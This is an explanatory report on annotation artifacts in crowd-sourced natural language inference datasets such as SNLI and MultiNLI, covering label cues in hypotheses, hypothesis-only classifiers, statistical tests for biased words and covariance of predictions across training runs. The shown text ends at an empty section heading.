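# Annotation artifacts in crowd-sourced natural language inference data and correlated model predictions

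## The task, the datasets and three meanings of correlated predictions

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true, makes it false, or leaves the matter open. Researchers use the task to test how well a computer model captures what sentences mean, because doing it properly requires handling word meaning, quantity, tense, negation and everyday knowledge.

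Crowd workers, people hired online for small tasks, wrote one of the two sentences in each example of the large NLI datasets. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that these datasets contain annotation artifacts, patterns that predict the label and come from how people produced the examples. For instance, the word "nobody" in a hypothesis strongly suggests that the hypothesis contradicts its premise. A model can learn such a pattern as a shortcut, and its answers to all the examples with that pattern then depend on one rule. If repeated training runs of the same model differ in how closely they follow the rule, whole groups of examples turn out right or wrong together. This can be called "correlated predictions", but the phrase also describes two other phenomena that are easy to confuse with it.

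### The task and its three labels

The usual labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral. Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must be true, so its label is entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, but the dogs could be old and there may be no stick, so the label is neutral. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because the dogs cannot run and sit at the same time.

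The contradiction label depends on the assumption that both sentences describe the same scene. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) give the example of one sentence saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and another saying that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The two contradict each other only if they refer to the same boat. Without the assumption, hardly any pair of sentences would be a contradiction, but if it is applied everywhere, a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradicts a sentence about somebody's lunch. They addressed this by tying both sentences to a single photograph.

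### The making of SNLI and MultiNLI

That remedy produced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI. Earlier hand-labelled collections from the main series of NLI competitions held fewer than a thousand examples each. SNLI has 570,152, with 550,152 for training and 10,000 each for development and testing. Nearly all the premises are captions from Flickr30k, an existing collection of about 160,000 descriptions of some 30,000 photographs. A worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform saw a caption, without the photograph, and three empty boxes. The worker wrote a caption that was definitely true of the photo in the first box, one that might be true in the second, and one that was definitely false in the third. The dog sentences above are the example from the instructions. About 2,500 workers took part, and their hypotheses average 8.3 words and punctuation marks, compared with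 14.1 for the premises.

Each worker at this stage received a label and made up a sentence to fit it, rather than judging a pair of sentences that already existed. Because every caption needed one sentence for each label, the three labels are almost equally common, and a model that always gives the same answer gets about a third of the examples right.

Bowman and colleagues then had four more workers label about a tenth of the pairs, including all of the development and test sets. A pair's final label is the one that at least three of the five people chose, counting the original writer. At least three people agreed on 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed on 58%. Most training pairs did not go through this check and have only the label the writer intended.

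Photo captions cover a narrow range of English and rarely mention beliefs, past events or what ought to happen. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, therefore repeated the data collection with premises from ten genres. Nine come from the Open American National Corpus and include telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and articles from the magazine *Slate*; the tenth is fiction. The resulting dataset, MultiNLI (often MNLI), has about 433,000 pairs, of which 392,702 are for training. Only five of the ten genres appear in the training data. The "matched" development and test sets cover those five and the "mismatched" sets cover the other five, so researchers can test a model on genres absent from its training data.

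MultiNLI took its source sentences from different places than SNLI but used nearly the same writing procedure. For each sentence they read, its 387 workers wrote three others: one "definitely correct", one that "might be correct" and one "definitely incorrect". Any habits this kind of request encourages should therefore appear in both datasets.

Neither dataset is new, but researchers still use MultiNLI. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) ran eight large language models on it and concluded that shortcuts in the data explain why the models can still answer many of its questions when every noun is removed.

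### Training runs and evaluation sets

Most of the experiments on correlated predictions in NLI use BERT, a language model from Google, or one of its relatives. These models have already been trained on a large body of ordinary text. Researchers fine-tune them for NLI by adding a small new layer that outputs one of the three labels and continuing the training on SNLI or MultiNLI.

In fine-tuning, the new layer starts from random numbers, and the training examples arrive in a random order. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, determines both. Training once with a given seed is called a training run, and two runs that differ only in their seeds produce somewhat different models. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the larger version of BERT hundreds of times on each of four language tasks. Performance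 varied substantially from run to run, even though the new layer held only 0.0006% of the model's parameters. The starting weights and the order of the data contributed about equally to this variation.

Researchers evaluate a model on examples it was not trained on. A validation set (or development set) comes from the same process as the training data, and researchers normally use it to choose between models or decide when to stop training. The labels of MultiNLI's test set are not public, so many studies report results on the development set instead and don't use it for those decisions.

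An analysis set is built to expose a particular weakness that its makers suspect. The most important one here is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* to detect whether models use three rules based on overlap between the two sentences. For each rule, they wrote ten templates with slots for nouns and verbs and generated 1,000 examples from each template, for a total of 30,000. The rule gives the right answer in half of the templates and the wrong answer in the other half. HANS merges neutral and contradiction into a single label, non-entailment, so random guessing scores 50%. Examples from one template are much more alike than examples from MultiNLI.

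### Covariance of two correctness indicators

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, give each example $i$ a correctness indicator $C_i$ to define precisely what it means for two examples to be "right together". The indicator is 1 if a run answers the example correctly and 0 if not. In a single run it is a fixed number. Over many runs with different seeds it is a random variable, because changing the seed sometimes changes the answer, and its average is the share of runs that get the example right.

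The covariance of two indicators compares how often both examples are right in the same run with how often that would happen if they had nothing to do with each other:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(C_i, C_j) = P(C_i = 1 \text{ and } C_j = 1) - P(C_i = 1)\,P(C_j = 1)$$

The covariance is positive when runs tend to get both examples right or both wrong, and negative when runs that get one right tend to get the other wrong. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two examples' standard deviations, which puts it on a scale from −1 to 1. An example that a share $p$ of runs get right has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

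Here are four invented runs and four examples:

| | Example A | Example B | Example C | Example D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Run 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Run 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A, B and C are equally hard, since two of the four runs get each of them right. Two runs get both A and B right, so the covariance of A and B is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the largest possible for two such indicators, and their correlation is 1. Only one run gets both A and C right, so their covariance is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0, and knowing whether a run got A right doesn't help predict whether it got C right. On a test made up of just A and B, two runs would score 100% and two would score 0%. On a test of A and C, one run would score 100%, one would score 0% and two would score 50%. The average is the same on both tests, but the scores are more spread out on the first,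 which is why covariance between examples matters when reporting a test score.

Example D is wrong in every run. Its covariance with anything is zero, because an indicator that never moves cannot move together with another one. (Its correlation is undefined, as the formula would divide by zero.)

Real pairs exist near both extremes. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained an image classifier 60,000 times and tracked its predictions on two test images. It classified one correctly in 36.2% of runs and the other in 60.7%. If the errors were unrelated, it would classify both correctly in 21.97% of runs, and it did so in 21.83%. At the other extreme, the highest covariance that Zhou and colleagues found between two HANS examples over ten runs of BERT was 0.278. This is slightly above the theoretical maximum of 0.25 because sample estimates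 usually divide by the number of runs minus one. With that convention, two examples have a covariance of 0.278 if the model gets both right in five runs and both wrong in the other five.

### Three things that "correlated" can mean

It helps to keep the table in mind, with runs as rows and examples as columns.

Reliance on a cue means that a single model applies the same rule to many examples. The broadest rule that HANS targets is answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. This rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". It gives the same answer, now wrong, if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI, and all four answered "entailment" to nearly everything in HANS. The models were almost always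 right where that was the correct label, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% where it was not. One training run per model is enough to observe this, without comparing random seeds.

Inter-example covariance measures whether a model's results on two examples vary together across training runs, so estimating it takes many runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the initial weights of the new classification layer and the order of the training examples. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the matched development set. On the HANS examples that swap subject and object ("The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor"), the runs scored anywhere from 0% to 66%. If the answers to a thousand such examples varied independently, the variations would largely cancel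 and the runs would have similar scores. The wide spread means that runs get many of these examples right or wrong together.

Relying more on a cue does not always make a model's answers covary more, and total reliance produces no covariance. The same 100 runs show this on the passive sentences in HANS, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", which does not entail "The senators helped the managers". No run scored above 4% on these. Nearly every run followed the overlap rule nearly every time, so the indicators were almost always 0, as in column D, and the examples had next to no variation to share. Someone who looked only at how much scores vary between runs would think the passives were one of the more dependable parts of the test.

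Covariance does not prove that there is a shortcut, either. Jordan found plenty of it in image classifiers after short training, when some runs were better than others overall, and very little after full training. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) examines a related case, in which one trained language model answers the same list of questions repeatedly. The model's knowledge is the same on every pass, so it cannot explain why the model gets two questions right on the same passes and wrong on the others. The cause must be something the questions share within a pass. Ali found this structure when all the questions in a pass shared a random seed or a set of worked examples in the prompt, and detected none when every answer had its own seed.

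Agreement between models here means that different models make the same mistake on the same example. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this, since two accurate models agree most of the time because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts only the questions that both models get wrong. Among 71 language models on a multiple-choice test with three wrong options per question, pairs picked the same wrong option on about 60% of these questions, compared with 33% for random picks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that mistakes grow more similar as models become more capable. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects further for chance by also accounting for wrong options that most models choose anyway.

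Models can agree completely on examples that contribute nothing to the covariance between their results. In the experiment with 100 BERT runs, McCoy and colleagues found that every run got 526 of the 9,815 development set examples wrong and 6,526 right. These examples add nothing to the covariance because their indicators never change from run to run. Some of the 526 probably have the wrong label in the dataset, in which case the shared "mistake" comes from the label rather than the models. High covariance requires runs that disagree. In the table, A and B are perfectly correlated because runs 1 and 2 differ from runs 3 and 4 on both.

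The main question about annotation artifacts is how reliance on a cue leads to inter-example covariance. This seems to require a group of examples that one rule covers and training runs that follow the rule to different degrees. The writing procedure behind SNLI and MultiNLI largely supplies such a group.

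## How crowd-sourced writing puts label cues in the hypothesis

SNLI workers read a caption and wrote three sentences about it, with little reason to be original. An easy way to write a sentence that must be true is to repeat the caption with less detail. For a sentence that might be true, a worker can add a detail that the caption leaves out. For a false sentence, a worker can claim that nobody is there or that everyone is asleep. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers adopted tricks like these to get through the task quickly. The labels are still mostly correct, but each trick has its own vocabulary. Since the worker writes only the hypothesis, that vocabulary can reveal the label to someone who has never seen the premise.

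### From writing habits to cues

One SNLI premise and its three hypotheses show all of these habits. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The entailed hypothesis, "There are at least three people on a loading dock", leaves out the people's sexes and the bamboo sticks, and gives a minimum number of people instead of an exact one. The neutral hypothesis adds a motive: "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." The contradiction adds the word "not": "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

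Gururangan and colleagues found that certain features of hypotheses recur with each label across the training data, which makes them cues to the label. In entailed hypotheses, general words replace specific ones, such as "animal" for "dog", "instrument" for "guitar" and "outdoors" for "beach", and "some" or "at least" replaces exact numbers. Neutral hypotheses contain adjectives such as "tall" and "sad", superlatives such as "first" and "favorite", and clauses that give a cause or purpose. Contradictions contain negations such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". They also contain "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, "naked", which contradicts any description of clothes, and "cat", which is probably common because the photographs show so many dogs.

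Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, listed ten of the words most typical of SNLI contradictions. Three are about sleep ("sleeping", "asleep", "sleeps") and four are about absence ("nobody", "no", "alone", "empty"). Poliak and colleagues point out that the task gave workers neither guidance nor an incentive to think of anything less obvious.

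Hypothesis length is also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), whereas 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. About half of all hypotheses with at least twelve tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailed. Some workers seem to have written entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Length is a weaker cue in MultiNLI, possibly because its genres are varied.

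Haste explains only part of this. A vague sentence is true in more situations than a detailed one, so short, general hypotheses would probably be entailed more often than long, specific ones even if they hadn't been written for this task. The writing task exaggerates that existing connection, but the word "cat" has no similar connection to the label it predicts.

Some of the habits may come from the instructions. Every SNLI worker saw an example about two dogs. Its entailed sentence ("There are animals outdoors") contains two of the strongest entailment cues in the finished dataset and leaves out the number of dogs. Its neutral sentence adds a purpose ("to catch a stick"). Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the example likely primed workers to use particular words and strategies. This is plausible but hard to prove from SNLI alone, because some workers would have chosen "animal" anyway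 as the obvious generalisation of "dog".

### Predicting the label without the premise

A hypothesis-only classifier measures how well all the cues together predict the label. It learns from hypotheses and their labels, then labels new hypotheses without seeing their premises. If the hypotheses contained no cues to the label, it could do no better than always choosing the most common label.

Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and pairs of neighbouring words. It correctly labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set, 53.9% of MultiNLI's matched set and 52.3% of its mismatched set. The cues are thus weaker in MultiNLI but mostly carry over to new genres.

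Two other groups found the same thing at about the same time. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, used naive Bayes, a method based on which words occur, regardless of their order. Poliak and colleagues used InferSent, a neural network that processes the words in order. Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *PECO*, later repeated the test with RoBERTa-large, a variant of BERT.

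| Dataset | Classifier | Source | Accuracy from hypothesis alone | Always choosing the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | naive Bayes | Tsuchiya | 63.3% | 34.3% |
| SNLI | fastText | Gururangan and colleagues | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| SNLI | InferSent | Poliak and colleagues | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| SNLI | RoBERTa-large | Saxon and colleagues | 71.6% | 33.8% |
| MultiNLI, matched | fastText | Gururangan and colleagues | 53.9% | 35.4% |
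| MultiNLI, matched | InferSent | Poliak and colleagues | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SICK | naive Bayes | Tsuchiya | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| SICK | RoBERTa-large | Saxon and colleagues | 60.0% | 56.0% |

The choice of classifier makes little difference in the SNLI rows. A word-counting method from long before deep learning scores within about eight points of a large pretrained network, so most of the label cues in the hypothesis must be in its wording.

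These scores include answers that are correct by chance. Suppose the classifier determines the label from the hypothesis for some examples and picks at random among the three labels for the rest. A score of 67% then means that it determines the label for about half of SNLI, and 53.9% means about three tenths of MultiNLI. This is only a rough guide, because real classifiers have stronger evidence for some examples than for others. Researchers use the test examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, called the hard subset, to test models that do see the premise.

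Tsuchiya's comparison of SNLI with SICK, an older NLI dataset, suggests that the writing task is the source of the label cues. Both datasets draw on Flickr30k captions and have sentences of similar length, but SICK's makers derived its sentences from the originals with hand-written rules, while workers wrote SNLI's hypotheses. On SICK, naive Bayes did no better than always answering "neutral". Tsuchiya offers the different origin of the sentences as a possible cause.

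Differences in size and label balance complicate the comparison between SICK and SNLI. SICK has 4,500 training examples, while SNLI has about 550,000. More than half of SICK is neutral, so a classifier trained on so few examples will tend to predict that label. Naive Bayes chose "neutral" for all but eight of the 4,927 test examples. RoBERTa-large, which needs fewer examples, beat always guessing the most common label by 4 points on SICK, compared with almost 38 on SNLI.

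Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only classifier on ten datasets, and their results show that a high score can have causes other than workers' habits. The classifier beat always guessing the most common label on six datasets. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two for which people had written hypotheses to fit a label. But it also scored 86.6%, against 65.4% for the most common label, on a dataset whose hypotheses come from fixed templates. Many of those hypotheses are sentences like "Experts were sentient" or "The campaign was sentient", which anyone can judge without a premise. In another dataset, a program had swapped single words in existing sentences, and the swaps that changed the meaning often broke the grammar as well. Among hypotheses that the classifier labeled correctly, 88% of a sample of 50 "entailed" ones were grammatical, compared with 20%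 of 50 "not entailed" ones. Because the score reflects any cue in the hypothesis, finding out whether workers' habits are responsible requires looking at the words.

Models trained on this data can still use these cues. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained ELECTRA-small, a compact language model, on SNLI. It scored 89.4% with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the main cues for contradiction. Its hypothesis-only model's average confidence was higher for contradictions (0.84) than for neutral (0.62) or entailed (0.58) hypotheses.

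Datasets other than SNLI and MultiNLI have the same problem. Saxon and colleagues found that a model given only the hypotheses reaches 61.5% accuracy on OCNLI, a Chinese dataset from 2020 whose most common label accounts for 36.8% of examples. The fact-checking dataset FEVER has a similar weakness. According to *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026), models that see only its claims remain competitive with models that also read the evidence.

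### Which words give the label away

Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{label})}$$

The fraction equals the label's share among hypotheses with the word, divided by the label's share among all hypotheses. With three equally common labels, a word's PMI with a label is log 1 = 0 if the word is equally common under all three, and log 3 (about 1.1 with natural logarithms) if it occurs only with that label.

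A word that occurs only once in the dataset also gets this maximum, since its one occurrence has one label. To keep such words off the list, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to each word's count for each label. For a word that occurs three times, always in contradictions, this lowers the contradiction share from 100% to 103/303, or 34%, which is almost uninformative. According to Román Jaimes, the phrase "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in the SNLI training data, always in contradictions. After smoothing, its contradiction share is still 1,884/2,084, or 90%.

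Even the strongest cues are fairly rare. "Because" is one of the top five words for neutral in MultiNLI and occurs in 4.1% of neutral training hypotheses. "Nobody is" appears in about one in 300 SNLI hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues infer from these low frequencies that workers used many different strategies. A classifier that scores 67% must therefore rely on more than a handful of words like "nobody".

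Label cues can span several words. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) searched for patterns of up to three words, allowing gaps between them. Of the SNLI hypotheses that contain "video games", 85.2% are contradictions, presumably because few people in the photographs are playing video games. A classifier that used only these patterns reached 64.4% on SNLI, compared with 60.2% for one that used only single words.

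Some patterns cannot be predicted from their parts. Hypotheses containing "a human" are labeled entailment in 96.4% of cases, but those containing "tall human" are labeled neutral in 99.7%. Crowd workers seem to have replaced the person in the premise with "a human" to write a true sentence, then added an adjective to write one that might be true.

### Why more data does not remove a cue

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) use a simple model to show that such quirks do not even out, however big the dataset.

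The model is a form of rejection sampling, which draws items at random and discards some of them. Let the label $y$ be 0 or 1, and let $x$ be 1 if an example contains a certain word. In the initial pool of examples, the word is uncorrelated with the label, so half of the examples with the word have label 1. A person draws an example from the pool. If it contains the word and has label 0, the person rejects it with probability $r$ and draws again. Otherwise, the person adds it to the dataset. For "nobody", label 1 would stand for contradiction and $r$ would be close to 1, since hardly any workers use the word when asked to write a true sentence.

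Let $f$ be the share of examples in the pool that contain the word, and let $A$ be the probability that the procedure ends with an example that has both the word and label 1. This happens on the first draw with probability $f/2$. With probability $fr/2$ the person rejects the first draw and starts again, and the chance of ending with such an example is then $A$, just as before:

$$A = \frac{f}{2} + \frac{fr}{2}A \quad\text{so}\quad A = \frac{f}{2 - fr}$$

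Let $B$ be the probability of ending with an example that has the word and either label. Examples with label 0 now count as well if they escape rejection, which adds $f(1-r)/2$:

$$B = \frac{f}{2} + \frac{f(1-r)}{2} + \frac{fr}{2}B \quad\text{so}\quad B = \frac{f(2-r)}{2 - fr}$$

The share of label 1 among examples with the word is $A$ divided by $B$:

$$p(y = 1 \mid x = 1) = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

Counting drafts gives the same result. Of 200 drafts with the word, 100 have each label. If the person throws away half of those with label 0, 100 drafts with label 1 and 50 with label 0 remain, so label 1's share is two thirds, which is 1/(2 − 0.5). With no rejection the share is one half, and with $r = 0.9$ it is 91%. The share doesn't depend on the word's frequency $f$, so the same bias distorts rare and common words equally.

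The expected share, 1/(2 − r), also doesn't depend on the number of examples. In a dataset where the word occurs $n$ times, the observed share varies around this value with variance $(1-r)/\big((2-r)^2 n\big)$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. With a mild bias of $r = 0.2$, the true share is 55.6%. The standard deviation is about 5 points after 100 occurrences, which makes the cue hard to tell from noise, but only half a point after 10,000, when the cue is clear. A larger dataset from the same procedure therefore has more detectable cues and gives a model more evidence from which to learn them.

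The same reasoning works for three labels. If the person rejects examples with each of the other two labels at rate $r$, the share becomes $1/(3 - 2r)$. An $r$ of 0.25 therefore raises the share from one third to 40%.

Rejection sampling is meant to approximate the effect of biased writing on the data. Mechanical Turk workers did not actually draw sentences from an unbiased pool, and Gardner and colleagues say they are not proposing a theory of how people write. Rejection sampling also captures only preferences about single words, so it cannot produce anything like the "tall human" pattern.

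Using more workers, rather than collecting more sentences, could in principle help, because workers' preferences cancel out in the pooled data if they are unrelated. Preferences remain if workers share them because they speak the same language, hold the same stereotypes or have read the same instructions, such as the example about two dogs that every SNLI worker read.

### A test for weak cues

If nearly every word deviates a little from an even split, it would be useful to know which deviations are more than chance. Gardner and colleagues use a standard test for proportions. With $\hat{p}$ for the observed share of a label among $n$ occurrences of a word, and $p_0$ for the share expected without bias,

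$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}$$

The denominator is the standard deviation that chance alone would produce, so $z$ measures how far the word is from an even split, in standard deviations. For SNLI, $p_0$ is 1/3.

Suppose 40% of a word's occurrences are in neutral hypotheses. If the word occurs 900 times, the denominator is the square root of 0.2222/900, or 0.0157, and $z$ is 0.0667/0.0157, about 4.2. If it occurs 3,600 times, the denominator halves and $z$ doubles to 8.5.

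SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so testing each one at a 1% significance level would flag some 280 by chance alone. Gardner and colleagues therefore apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 1% by the number of words tested and raises the threshold for $z$ to almost 5. The word with 900 occurrences has a $z$ of 4.2, which would normally be very strong evidence of bias, but it now passes as possibly unbiased. The word with 3,600 occurrences still fails. A word with a 40% share needs roughly 1,200 occurrences to exceed the threshold, and a word that occurs only 50 times needs a share of about 66%.

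PMI gives both versions of the word the same value, log 1.2 (about 0.18), however often the word occurs. This is far too low for a list of top words. The $z$-test ranks the two versions very differently. In SNLI, the words with the highest $z$ for neutral are "for" and "to". For entailment, "there" ranks first and "near" fifth. These ordinary words fit the writing habits well. "To" and "for" introduce purposes, and "there" opens sentences like "There are animals outdoors."

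A cue can have a high $z$ and still be weak. If 40% of the hypotheses containing a word are neutral, someone who answers "neutral" whenever it appears is wrong 60% of the time. Weak cues matter because a classifier can combine them. Suppose a hypothesis has five words, each with a 40% share for neutral and 30% for each of the other labels. If the words occur independently of one another within each label, the odds multiply, and neutral becomes (0.4/0.3)⁵, or about 4.2, times as likely as either alternative, which gives it a probability of 68%. Real words are not independent and often favor different labels, but this is essentially how naive Bayes reaches 63.3% on SNLI. Gardner and colleagues also used the test to check whether trained models respond to the flagged words, and later researchers adapted it to filter data.

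### Whether every single-word correlation is spurious

The test assumes that in an unbiased dataset, the examples containing any given word would be split evenly among the labels. Gardner and colleagues defend this assumption as a principle. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature alone carries information about the label. They argue that language understanding is such a task because context can always overturn the effect of a word. "Amazing" usually appears in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows about negation and sarcasm and would not judge a review by that word alone. A model that does so has learned how people tend to write reviews. On this view, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, including those that seem reasonable.

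Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that such correlations can arise without biased annotators. His toy example is a grammar for short reviews, in which a writer can praise a dish directly ("was delicious") or by denying a fault ("wasn't disappointing"), and can criticise it in the same two ways. The verb and the adjective would each be uncorrelated with the verdict only if writers chose the negated form exactly half the time, which nobody does. Each further rule in the grammar adds another condition, so a corpus in which no word is informative would be extremely rare.

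Eisenstein also thinks that the principle lumps together two kinds of correlation. For example, "pizza" and "amazing" might both be correlated with good reviews. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" leaves the review good, but if "amazing" is changed to "greasy", the review is no longer good. Correlations like the one with "pizza" are the ones worth removing, since they are likely to fail when the writers have different tastes. Telling the two kinds apart takes knowledge of the task, which can't be obtained by counting words and labels.

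Negation is associated with contradiction in NLI datasets for two reasons, according to *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022). It changes what a sentence means, and crowd workers tended to negate the premise. Only the second reason is an artifact, but counts of how often negation appears with each label combine the two. The paper also distinguishes whether a feature is necessary for a label (changing the feature would change the label) from whether it is sufficient (adding the feature would be enough to produce the label). Given the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" is a contradiction, but it stops being one if "not" is deleted. "Not" is therefore necessary here, though far from sufficient, and a model that ignored it would be wrong.

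Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that if context can overturn what a single word suggests, it can do the same to a pair of words. They construct a training set with "very good" and "not bad" as positive and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, yet a model can memorise the four pairs and then fail on "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well would remove this shortcut, but in such a small dataset it would leave nothing to learn. In general, once every combination of words up to the length of the longest text is balanced, the text contains no information about the label. They also doubt that such balancing is desirable. People often rely on default assumptions, for instance that someone who receives a gift is happy, and a model without them would understand less.

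These objections are convincing against the principle as a definition of what is wrong with a dataset, but they are much weaker against the test. A high $z$ shows that a word and a label occur together more often than chance would explain, and a person then has to decide why. This is easy for most of the SNLI cues, since no theory of meaning makes "cat" a sign of contradiction. Correlated predictions can arise whether or not a word's meaning explains its link to the label, because "not" and "cat" can both lead a model to apply one rule to many examples.

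### Hypotheses written by language models

If the habits come from hurried people, one remedy would be to have language models write the hypotheses instead. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave the SNLI instructions, almost word for word, to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all models from 2023. Each model wrote hypotheses for a third of the SNLI training premises, which produced 133,629 training examples per model. Proebsting and Poliak then trained hypothesis-only classifiers on these examples.

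The cues were much stronger in the model-written data. A BERT classifier given only the hypotheses scored 72% on the human-written data, 86% on Mistral's, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's. Naive Bayes restricted to the ten most informative words scored above 60% on each of the three model-written datasets, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label.

When Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 examples from each source by hand, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's, so careless labelling does not explain the cues. GPT-4's examples were mostly correct but repetitive. For the premise "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", its contradiction was "Two women are swimming in a pool." An earlier version of the study, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024), found "swimming in a pool"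 in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's roughly 44,500 contradictions. Mistral often repeated "sitting on a bench".

The rejection-sampling model would predict this. Replacing 2,500 workers with one language model is the reverse of adding annotators, because it leaves no differences in taste to cancel out.

The experiment also shows that priming by a single example in the instructions can affect the wording of tens of thousands of sentences. "There", the first word of the entailment example "There are animals outdoors", occurs in 16,707 of Mistral's hypotheses, and 99% of those are entailed. "Sitting" and "couch", from the contradiction example, are contradiction cues in Mistral's data, and "someone" and "catch", from the neutral example, are neutral cues in Llama's. This doesn't prove that people also copied from the examples, because language models are known to copy from their prompts.

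The cues in model-written hypotheses partly match those in human-written ones. A BERT classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, well above its 72% on SNLI itself. GPT-4 probably used similar patterns more consistently, rather than repeating SNLI examples from its training data. Its hypotheses share few words with the SNLI hypotheses for the same premises and labels, and a manual review of thousands of examples found different content. Human-written and model-written data are also becoming harder to separate. Proebsting and Poliak cite an estimate that 33–46% of the crowd workers on one summarisation task had probably used a language model.

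Builders of more recent datasets try to forbid the cues. For *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write examples about the cultures of eight Southeast Asian countries under set rules. A contradiction could not simply negate the premise, a neutral hypothesis could not contain words like "might", and hypotheses for the same premise could differ in length by at most four words. They also removed examples that simple classifiers solved, and native speakers checked the rest.

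Chomphooyod and colleagues looked for remaining cues in the dataset by giving two versions of Google's Gemma model only the hypotheses. The models scored between 21% and 29% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while random guessing would give 33.3%. They conclude that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because they prompted the models without training them on SEA-NLI hypotheses and labels. The classifier that scored 67% on SNLI had learned which words go with which label from about 550,000 labelled hypotheses. A prompted model has had no chance to learn these patterns in a new dataset. Without a premise, it may sensibly answer "neutral" most of the time. On balanced data, a model that always answers "neutral" gets an F1 of only 16.7%, even though it is right a third of the time. A score below 33.3% is therefore not evidence that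 the hypotheses are uninformative.

Chomphooyod and colleagues' own check on length suggests that the hypotheses in SEA-NLI still contain label cues after filtering. Entailed hypotheses tend to be the longest and neutral ones the shortest. Guessing labels from this order alone gives an F1 of 39.0% on the main part of the dataset, down from 51.0% before filtering. It gives 54.0% on a harder part, but the labels there are unbalanced in a way that favours the rule. SNLI has the opposite order, with long neutral hypotheses and short entailed ones. Length would therefore mislead a model that had learned SNLI's pattern, but a classifier trained on SEA-NLI could learn the new one. The direct test would be to train a classifier on some of the SEA-NLI hypotheses and see how well it labels the others.

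## Whether trained models use the cues

The success of hypothesis-only classifiers does not prove that a model trained on both sentences uses the same cues. If such a model answers "contradiction" to a hypothesis that begins with "nobody", it may have reacted to that word alone or compared the two sentences and found a conflict. An ordinary test score can't distinguish these explanations, because the cue usually points to the correct label. To distinguish them, researchers need to use examples in which the cue points to the wrong label, or change only the cue or only the premise in an example.

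### Easy and hard examples

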